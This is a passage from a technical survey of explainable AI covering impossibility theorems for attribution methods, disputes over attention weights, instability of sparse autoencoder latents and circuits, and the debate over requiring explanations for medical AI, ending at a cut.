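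The examples include recourse on a wine-quality dataset and spurious features on CIFAR-10. In both, the tests' sensitivity and specificity fell close to the line for random guessing. Their accuracy was sometimes above 50% because the right answers were unevenly split. If the output increases with a feature in 70% of networks, always answering "increases" is right 70% of the time. The tests based on attributions did no better than this kind of guessing.

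The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better in some of the comparisons. The theorem doesn't cover them, since none of them is complete in general. They also measure the model's behaviour near the input, which is what matters here. If a model rises throughout the neighbourhood or falls throughout it, the sign of a non-zero slope at the input shows which, whatever the model does elsewhere. In the opening example, the slope of 0.5 correctly indicates that a higher rating helps.

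The gradient's advantage has limits, since a slope of 0.5 at a rating of 1 doesn't show that the score moves the other way below 2/3. If the slope changes by at most $L$ per unit, its sign is reliable for input changes smaller than the size of the slope divided by $L$, here $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. ReLU networks have no such $L$, because their slope can jump, and a user usually doesn't know where. The gradient can also miss a spurious feature, since a model may be flat at the input and start to vary a little further away. SmoothGrad would catch the feature if its noise reached far enough, but then it might also pick up slopes from outside the neighbourhood.

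### Misreadings of the theorem

Attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity cannot, on their own, guarantee how the model behaves near the input. The word "impossibility" has led people to think the theorem proves more than this. Completeness and linearity are compatible, and Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP have both.

SHAP can answer both the recourse and the spurious-feature question if the user knows that the model is linear. She can divide each attribution by the feature's distance from its baseline mean to get the exact coefficient. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because a class of linear models contains nothing like models B to E. If the lender forced the score to rise with income during training, the direction of income's effect would be equally certain, but the constraint would establish it without SHAP. A complete method's guarantee also still holds for questions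 about the difference from the baseline.

Other methods may succeed, as the gradient does for small changes. But dropping one of the two properties doesn't by itself make a method succeed. SHAP with the conditional value function can lose linearity, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it, but it also gives -0.25 in the opening example because there is only one feature. When features are independent, it gives the same numbers as marginal SHAP, and the proof applies unchanged.

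"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case, because sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all models in the class. A rule could work for nearly every model anyone has trained and still have a sensitivity and specificity of zero. The result therefore does not mean that a user who relies on SHAP is wrong about half of all applicants.

### Is the worst case relevant?

This last point is also the main objection to the theorem. If the bad models are freaks, a practitioner can ignore them.

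Bilodeau and colleagues answer with an average-case result that uses the family $f(x) = ax^n - x$. The opening example has $a = 0.75$ and $n = 2$. At $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, the attribution is $a - 1$ and the slope is $an - 1$, so their signs conflict whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and 1. If $a$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the attribution gives the wrong sign for the slope in half of the quadratic models and in 90% of those with $n = 10$. These models are smooth curves with a single turning point, so the failure doesn't require an unusual model.

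But an average depends on which models it includes. If $a$ is instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, with $n = 2$, the sign of the attribution is right for all the falling models and two thirds of the rising ones, which is much better than chance. And a user who knew that her model belonged to the quadratic family would never go wrong, because an attribution of -0.25 could only come from $a = 0.75$. But she would be relying on knowledge of the model's family that the owner of a deep network doesn't have.

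The experiments answer the objection better, because nobody designed those networks to defeat SHAP and the test results were still close to chance. The experiments cover only some datasets, and attributions may well be more informative about models that are close to linear, as Han and colleagues' loan networks may have been. But a lender has to establish this for its own model. Someone who infers local behaviour from a SHAP value is assuming that the model's response doesn't change direction between the baseline and the applicant, and SHAP gives her no way to check that assumption.

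### Recourse and continuity

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can guarantee both recourse and robustness. This limit applies even to methods that give up completeness, the property that caused the trouble in the opening example.

The first requirement is that an attribution method be *recourse sensitive*, meaning that whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome by changing her input by at most $\delta$, the attributions point in a direction that gets her there. This requirement is lenient, because any direction that works will do, the length of the vector doesn't matter, and if no direction works, the attributions can be anything. A good enough outcome could be a favourable decision, a score that is higher by some fixed amount, or a probability that is higher by some percentage.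 The second requirement is that the attributions vary *continuously* with the input, so that people with nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. Earlier sections called this stability under small changes of the input.

Under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method can have both properties.

Suppose a program accepts an input if $|x|$ is at least 1, and people can change $x$ by at most 1. Someone at 0.2 can reach 1 but not -1, so her attribution must be positive to show which way to move. Someone at -0.2 can reach only -1, so his must be negative. If the attribution changes continuously between these two points, it must be zero somewhere between them. Everyone in that range can get accepted by moving in at least one direction, but an attribution of zero doesn't show which. The argument doesn't depend on how attributions are computed,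 so no formula can avoid this problem.

Fokkema and colleagues also give a more natural example than a loan rule that accepts both extremes. They made 53 grey-scale profile pictures, each showing a figure on a plain background, and a classifier that accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the figure and that of the background is large enough. The owner of a rejected picture can make the background darker. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based maps and one version of LIME did point towards a darker background. For another, every map gave all pixels the same value: zero for the gradient-based methods, a tiny negative value for SHAP, and a large positive value for the version of LIME that received the outline of the figure. These values conflict, and none of them helps the owner, because changing all pixels by the same amount doesn't change the contrast.

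Even a simple quadratic model, $f(x) = x^2$, produces the conflict. Suppose people want to raise their score by at least 1 and can change $x$ by at most 2. Those between -0.75 and 0.75 can succeed by moving in either direction, while those further right must move right and those further left must move left. SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for any noise width, which is continuous and points in a direction that works everywhere except at $x = 0$. There it is zero, although a move of 1 in either direction would be enough.

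Integrated Gradients fails more widely in another of their examples. The model is $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$, a bell-shaped curve with its peak at the baseline of 0, and the user wants a lower score. The attribution is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative on both sides of the peak. If users read it as a direction, they all move left. This lowers the score for someone at -2, but raises it for someone at 2, who moves towards the peak. Reversing the sign would help the person at 2 but fail the person at -2. Integrated Gradients was not built for this use, since its attributions divide up a difference in output and were never meant as directions to move in. The mismatch still matters because applicants and officers read them that way.

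### Ways out of the conflict

The conflict can disappear if fewer people have recourse. If people in the first example can change $x$ by only 0.7, nobody between -0.3 and 0.3 can get accepted. The attribution can be zero there, and $\phi(x) = x$ is continuous and points everyone else the right way. For models with one feature, and for people who can change only one of several features, Fokkema and colleagues show that a method with both properties exists exactly when the people with recourse can be split into groups, one for each direction, that don't touch one another. People who already have what they want need a group of their own, where the attribution may be zero.

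A counterfactual explanation is the natural choice for people who can change several features. It finds the nearest input that gets the desired decision and reports how that input differs from the current one. It always points to recourse if any is within reach. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the explanation is also continuous if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves the set.

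When the lender uses the smaller of the two ratings, the accepted inputs form a convex set. Suppose the pass mark is 5. The earlier applicants, with ratings of (4.00, 4.01) and (4.01, 4.00), had opposite gradients, but the nearest accepted input for both is (5, 5). Their counterfactual explanations are increases of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), which are practically the same, and both applicants would need to improve both ratings. If the lender used the larger rating instead, improving either one would be enough, and the accepted inputs would no longer form a convex set. The counterfactual explanation would then be an improvement in history alone for the first applicant and in income alone for the second.

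Fokkema and colleagues consider several responses for models that are not so convenient:

- Accept the jumps. With a fixed accepted region, the inputs with more than one nearest accepted input form a set of measure zero, so almost nobody sits exactly on a jump. But many people may sit close to one, and each of them has a near neighbour with very different advice.
- Use a model simple enough to have no jumps. A linear classifier qualifies, but adding one quadratic feature can bring the problem back.
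- Explain the decision with more abstract features. In the first example, the advice "increase the distance from zero" is correct for everyone and never jumps. In the profile pictures, the abstract feature would be contrast.
- Report several attributions, or all directions that work. If people in the first example can change $x$ by 1.1, those between -0.1 and 0.1 would see both directions and everyone else only one. Crossing a boundary then adds or removes an option, and nobody's advice flips into its opposite.

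Fokkema and colleagues call their ideas about changing the explanation task preliminary. Reporting several options seems the most useful of these for a lender because it also gives the applicant a choice, though a long list would be hard to use. Where none of these changes is possible, they put recourse before continuity. For an applicant that must be right, because advice that doesn't lead to acceptance is useless, while getting very different advice from a similar applicant is awkward.

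### Completeness and local behaviour

An older result explains why complete methods have trouble with local questions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, which divide the input space into regions and apply a single linear formula, $w \cdot x + b$, within each. They call a saliency map *weakly dependent* on the input if it depends only on the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the input's region, so it stays the same throughout that region. The gradient is weakly dependent because within a region it equals $w$.

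They prove that no saliency map can in general be both weakly dependent and complete. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one. The attributions needn't add up to the output, as long as some formula can recover it from the map and the input. The proof compares numbers of parameters. With $D$ features, a linear formula has $D$ weights and one bias, but a map has only $D$ numbers. Two different formulas must therefore share a map, and no recovery rule can get both outputs from the same map at every input in the region. (Counting is enough only if the map changes continuously with the parameters. The proof doesn't state this condition, but any practical method would meet it.)

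A similar argument applies to completeness relative to a baseline, except when the network has no bias terms or when the input and baseline lie in the same region, so that the bias cancels out.

Their example for Integrated Gradients shows what the conflict looks like. The model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ while both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ once both exceed 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), three inputs from the upper region get these attributions:

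| Input | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | More important feature under Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | $x_2$ |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | tie |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | $x_1$ |

The same formula applies to all three inputs, so the output is always three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Integrated Gradients still ranks $x_2$ first for the input nearest to the baseline, because most of the path from the baseline to that input runs through the lower region. Srinivas and Fleuret set the output to zero when only one feature exceeds 1, so their function has a jump, which a ReLU network's function can't have. Adding a function of $x_1$ whose slope rises from 1 to 3 to a function of $x_2$ whose slope falls from 3 to 1 gives the same attributions without a jump, and SHAP then gives them too.

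Their way out is to report more numbers. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)\cdot x + \nabla_b f(x)\cdot b$$

so the gradient for the inputs, together with a contribution from every bias in the network, accounts for the output exactly and is also weakly dependent. Srinivas and Fleuret call this collection the full-gradient. The price is that part of the explanation no longer concerns the input. For the model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the output is 1 and the slope is zero, and the full-gradient assigns the whole output to the constant 1 at the front. That is accurate, but it would mean little to an applicant.

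For images, they add the bias contributions to the map where the corresponding filters sit. The resulting map, FullGrad, did better than Grad-CAM, the gradient and Integrated Gradients in removal tests on photographs, with and without retraining. As they point out, FullGrad is still a single saliency map, so it loses the guarantee. Its standard version also discards signs, and it did poorly at choosing which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

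### How the three results differ

| | Bilodeau and colleagues | Fokkema and colleagues | Srinivas and Fleuret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | complete and linear | all that give one vector of attributions | all that give one number per feature |
| Models required | a rich class, with the baseline outside the neighbourhood | certain continuous models, including $x^2$ | piecewise linear, with biases |
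| What is impossible | a guarantee about nearby behaviour that beats guessing | recourse for everyone who can have it, with continuity | completeness with one map per linear region |
| Where it doesn't apply | linear models | convex accepted regions, for a favourable decision | linear models, networks without biases |

None of them concerns retraining, which Caraker and colleagues' theorem about correlated features covers, or how badly an explanation can fit outside its own neighbourhood, which the no free lunch theorem bounds. Fokkema and colleagues point out that their result covers many more methods than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, who can draw much more general conclusions because they consider only complete and linear methods. Counterfactual explanations aren't complete, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them.

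The model $f(x) = |x| - 1$, which accepts the same inputs as the example with recourse in both directions, shows which properties each method lacks. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give $|x|$. This attribution is complete and continuous, but it is positive on both sides of zero, so it points the person at -0.2 away from the only acceptance he can reach. The gradient is 1 to the right of zero and -1 to the left. It points both people the right way and is constant in each linear region, but it isn't complete, and it jumps at zero. Dividing the Integrated Gradients attribution by the change in the feature also gives 1 and -1, so the result points the right way but jumps at zero.

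## Conflicting explanations of language models

A language model's input features are words or parts of words, and attribution methods give conflicting answers about their importance, as they did on the medical abstracts. The model's internal parts seem to offer more direct evidence of how it works, but explanations based on them can also conflict.

### The dispute over attention weights

In 2019, researchers argued about whether a model's attention weights explain its predictions. The models turned each word $t$ of a text into a vector $h_t$, its hidden state. An attention layer then gave the words weights $\alpha_t$ that added up to 1, and the prediction depended on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Many papers treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

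If attention weights show which words matter to a model, they should agree with other measures of importance. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that they mostly don't. On movie reviews, Kendall's tau was 0.37 between the weights and the gradients, and about 0.3 between the weights and the effect of leaving out each word. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, though Jain and Wallace don't claim that gradients are the ground truth.

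If the weights explain a prediction, changing them should also change the prediction. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly the same. In one negative review, the model put a large weight on "waste", but the output stayed at 0.01 with other weights that emphasised "was" instead. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records that the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words decided those predictions.

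A likely reason is that these networks read the text in both directions, so the hidden state at "waste" can contain information from every other word. If each of three hidden states would give a review a score of -3 on its own, attention weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give -3. In a simpler network that encoded each word separately, tau between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the movie reviews.

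Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, after disconnecting the part of the network that computes attention. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On news articles, a model with equal weights for all words had an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model.

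Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete "adversarial" models to imitate the original's outputs while moving their attention away from it. This worked, though less dramatically than changing the weights text by text. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that looks at every word on its own, and measured its F1 score:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Movie reviews |
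|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on both kinds of review. The diabetes result is weaker evidence because that adversarial model had itself lost accuracy. The original weights clearly pick out informative words, but a word can be informative about the task even if this model didn't rely on it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that attention identifies useful words in the data than that it identifies the words the model used.

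The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that models can make the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation but not the only one, and that its value depends on whether the user wants a plausible account or a faithful one. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), considered the debate unlikely to end soon. Both papers drew their main conclusions from small recurrent networks with one attention layer, whereas most of today's language models are transformers, which stack many attention layers.

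### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Much of the newer work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. From the layer's activation vector $h$, it computes

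$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $z$ holds the strength of each dictionary entry, or latent, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. The TopK version does this by keeping only the $k$ largest strengths. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it. Many papers call latents "features", but they are not input features.

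A circuit is a part of a network that runs from input to output and reproduces some behaviour of the whole network. One much-studied behaviour is completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers switch off components, or replace their activations with those from another sentence, and keep the components that affect the answer. Then they try to work out what each one computes.

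### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

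Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words.

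The overlap depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such earlier results came from smaller dictionaries and an older design. They also found this design to be more stable than TopK.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they used another model, a smaller dictionary and only the decoder's directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable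 latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often describe the same region of activation space with different directions. For example, one run might find latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another along (2, 2, -1)/3, (-1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, -1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but no latent in the second has a similarity above 2/3 with any in the first, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all three as lost. Some overlap between runs would occur by chance, because the real unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's dimensions. But chance overlap doesn't explain why a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run did almost as well on another.

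More training data makes the latents more consistent, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, trained on small datasets, with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. Five million tokens were enough for a reconstruction close to the reference, but only 2% of the latents matched under a strict test. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents must converge as the data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the mismatch between autoencoders to the many local optima of the training problem, which casts doubt on the first condition. The ambiguous directions cast doubt on the second.

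### Latents from random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual quality scores for autoencoders depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that no word had a consistent representation.

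A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used it to judge whether the words highlighted in new examples had activated that latent. In the largest models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the small models.

The test resembles the randomisation tests for saliency maps, but Heap and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each network, and the scores rather than the explanations stayed about the same. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so a latent can respond to a single word, which makes it easy to describe and earns it a high score. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random ones. They therefore conclude that a high score doesn't prove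 that a latent reflects something the model learned, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Many circuits for one network

Some networks are small enough that researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

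Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, 535.8 different assignments of logic gates fitted the neurons of each circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons in total.

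The count of circuits exaggerates the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as different. But this can't explain why two different algorithms both passed. Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model, which performs many tasks, might also have fewer explanations, though nobody has shown this.

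Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can check whether the one they find is stable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the example sentences with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for one version of a task often fail on another version. With sentences like the one about Mary and John, this happened in all three models tested. The model may handle the two versions differently, so such a failure does not necessarily mean that the search went wrong.

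*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also finds instability, but mainly for one family of search methods and three simple tasks. It counts all connections equally, so a core set of connections could stay the same while the others change.

### How far the replies go

Researchers who study internal components can test their claims by intervening, for example by switching off a component to see whether the output changes. This checks a single claim better than a heat map, which only suggests that something matters. But it doesn't make the explanation unique, since both of the XOR algorithms had perfect scores on interventions.

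A circuit can pass a test of necessity without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components passed such tests, but removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks just as much. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

An intervention can also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, much as marginal SHAP runs a model on impossible inputs. Attributions have no special disadvantage here, since users can intervene on the input too.

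Another reply is that different explanations may be equally valid. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. More than one circuit may also be right because the network contains duplicates. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that networks trained on modular addition sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

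This reply is good enough for someone who wants to predict or steer a model. It is less helpful to someone who searches an autoencoder for a latent linked to dangerous behaviour and finds none, because an autoencoder trained with another seed might have contained one.

Better training may reduce the conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new autoencoder from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as a normal one and was more stable. They also list methods that put the latents in a fixed order of importance or train on text the language model has written. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead build named concepts into the language model during training.

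Agreement alone is weak evidence, though. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialized every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, so an earlier finding that latents match across layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

### What carries over from attribution methods

The theorems about attribution treat a model as a function of its inputs, so some of them also apply to a language model's output as a function of the numbers that encode its words. One of these is the no free lunch theorem. Another is Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on complete and linear methods, which applies if the class of possible models is rich enough and the user asks about small changes to those numbers. Its assumption about the baseline fails if the user instead asks what happens when a word is removed and the baseline is the text without that word.

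Caraker and colleagues' theorem also applies when two retrained versions of a language model rank the same two words in opposite orders.

None of these proofs directly covers attention weights, latents or circuits. Attention weights add up to 1, not to the change in output, a circuit need not include any numbers to add up, and two autoencoders trained with different seeds don't share a list of latents to rank. But if someone uses Integrated Gradients to score latents instead of words, the latents become the inputs to the rest of the network, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies under the same conditions.

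Seed dependence is only analogous to the Rashomon set. In both cases, many solutions perform about equally well, but retraining a loan model changes the model being explained, whereas retraining an autoencoder changes only the explanation. Anyone who defends both sets of latents therefore has to show that they describe the same thing. The XOR circuits resemble the lender's duplicate income records in that either copy is sufficient, but again no theorem connects the two cases.

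Other results don't apply even to word attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem requires a piecewise linear network, and standard transformers aren't piecewise linear because the function that produces their attention weights is curved. Fokkema and colleagues' conflict between recourse and continuity requires inputs that can change gradually, but text can change only by whole characters or words.

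## The argument that explanations are a false hope in medicine

In 2021, two papers argued that regulators should not require medical AI to explain its predictions. Both were mainly about software that gives a doctor a finding, such as pneumonia on an X-ray, and leaves the decision to her. The doctor wants to know whether the finding is right for her patient, unlike a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know how to change the model's output.

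### The argument step by step

The better-known paper is by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People expect explanations to win the trust of health-care staff, make the AI's decisions transparent and reduce bias.
2. Current methods fail in ways that can mislead a doctor who is deciding about one patient, so they are unlikely to deliver any of this at the bedside.
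3. Rigorous internal and external validation is a more direct way to reach the same goals.
4. Developers should therefore validate their models thoroughly, and explainability should not be a condition for using a model in the clinic.

Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. A network that relies on one hospital's watermark can pass internal validation, but its accuracy will drop in external validation. The drop can be detected without a saliency map, though a map might help find the cause.

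The third premise is most convincing for bias. Suppose a model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, including 873 of the 900 in the majority group (97%) but only 77 of the 100 in a minority group. Counting correct predictions by group reveals the gap, provided that somebody recorded the groups and tested enough patients in each. A saliency map describes a single prediction, so it can't show a difference in error rates.

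Ghassemi and colleagues oppose requiring explanations but don't call for banning them, a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note that Ghassemi and colleagues object to explanations of individual cases but accept that explanations can be useful in general. A developer who sees the same corner highlighted on hundreds of X-rays can edit out whatever is there and rerun the model. If the maps misled her, she has only lost an afternoon, whereas a doctor who trusts a misleading map may treat the wrong disease.

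### The interpretability gap

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the viewer has to infer why they mattered, a problem called the interpretability gap. Suppose a map of a chest X-ray highlights the lower left lung, in an area that contains a cloudy patch, part of the heart's outline and some scanner noise. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the network responded to the cloudy patch, but the map is equally consistent with a response to the heart's outline or the noise.

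The gap remains even if the map is correct. For example, two networks might use only a region of two pixels, with brightness 3 and 1, and ignore the rest of the picture. One outputs the sum of the two values and the other outputs twice their difference, so both output 4. With a black baseline, a complete method that scores whole regions gives this region 4 in both cases, even though one network responds to brightness and the other to contrast. If a different exposure made both pixels brighter by 1, the first output would rise to 6 and the second would stay at 4. Scores for single pixels would distinguish the two networks, but a doctor looking at a coloured patch wouldn't see the difference.

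Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while features in a health record have clear meanings. If an explanation singles out a patient's body mass index and glucose, the doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

This only narrows the gap. The doctor knows what "glucose" refers to, but she still has to supply the reason it affected the model's output.

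### Apparent understanding

The other paper, *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, appeared in *Science* a few months earlier. Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish interpretable models from explainable AI, in which a second algorithm fits a readable function to the black box's outputs. The readable function can't match the black box perfectly, or it would be the same function, so the reasons drawn from it may not be the actual ones. The doctor gets what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she understands the black box better.

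They also argue that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, which would make any doctor doubt the device. After a mistake, an investigator who follows the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place, especially if the system contains several black boxes. People also tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe, and become overconfident. A legal requirement for explanations would exclude models that are hard to approximate, which may be the most accurate ones for images or genetic data.

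Babic and colleagues describe explainable AI as a second model fitted to the black box. That is true of LIME, but the gradient comes from the black box itself, so the mismatch they describe is not inevitable. Ersatz understanding can still arise, because a user can mistake a correct answer to one question for the answer to another. Explanations may also be unstable because the model itself is unstable.

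Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how changing an input will affect the output has a "functional understanding" of the system, and can better judge how much weight to give its output. They also see a double standard, because hospitals rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement.

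Functional understanding is a sensible aim, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can't guarantee it for nearby changes. One of Hatherley and colleagues' own examples also weakens the case that there is a double standard. A manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when he really fears for his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but it is a poor guide to his behaviour, because he would still refuse if the money appeared. A doctor who uses an unfaithful explanation to predict a model's behaviour has the same problem.

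Babic and colleagues would rather let users change the inputs and see the model's new output. This is closer to post-hoc explanation than they suggest, because it is occlusion with a change that the doctor chooses. If she suspects that a blood pressure reading is wrong, she can enter another value and see the new predicted risk, which needs no interpretation.

### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this kind of experience in 2019. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise him as arguing that medicine often succeeds by relying on tested associations without a solid causal theory, so accuracy should come before explanation. Demanding explanations could make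 systems less accurate and delay those that would help patients.

Babic and colleagues make a similar comparison between AI and drugs. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts use it. FDA approval and use by other experts give physicians good grounds to trust the drug, and could do the same for AI.

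The history of medicine also shows that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Babic and colleagues cite such reversals to warn against trusting an explanation just because it is plausible.

Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison. They argue that hospitals demand different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because the operator has to control the ways it can fail. Nobody can explain some treatments, but they see this as a gap to fill and not a reason to accept more. AI also has weaknesses of its own. It can be biased against some groups of patients, become less reliable when the input data change, or rely on spurious features.

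These weaknesses call for closer supervision, but they don't show that explanations would provide it. Repeated validation could also catch a model that has lost accuracy after a hospital changed its scanners. A more serious problem is that comparing AI devices to drugs like lithium assumes similar evidence that both work. Doctors who trust lithium rely on trials in patients. According to Babic and colleagues, the FDA had cleared most AI devices because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without any clinical trial. Without such trials, the claim that a device works, even if we don't know why, is unproven. Babic and colleagues accept this, and want well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

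Mattioli and Pelillo report another reply, made by Christian Herzog and by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, that accuracy alone can't justify trust. Boge and Mosig also want medical explanations to meet scientific standards by being testable and tied to causal hypotheses. But a saliency map contains no hypothesis about the disease, so most of today's post-hoc methods would fail this standard too.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

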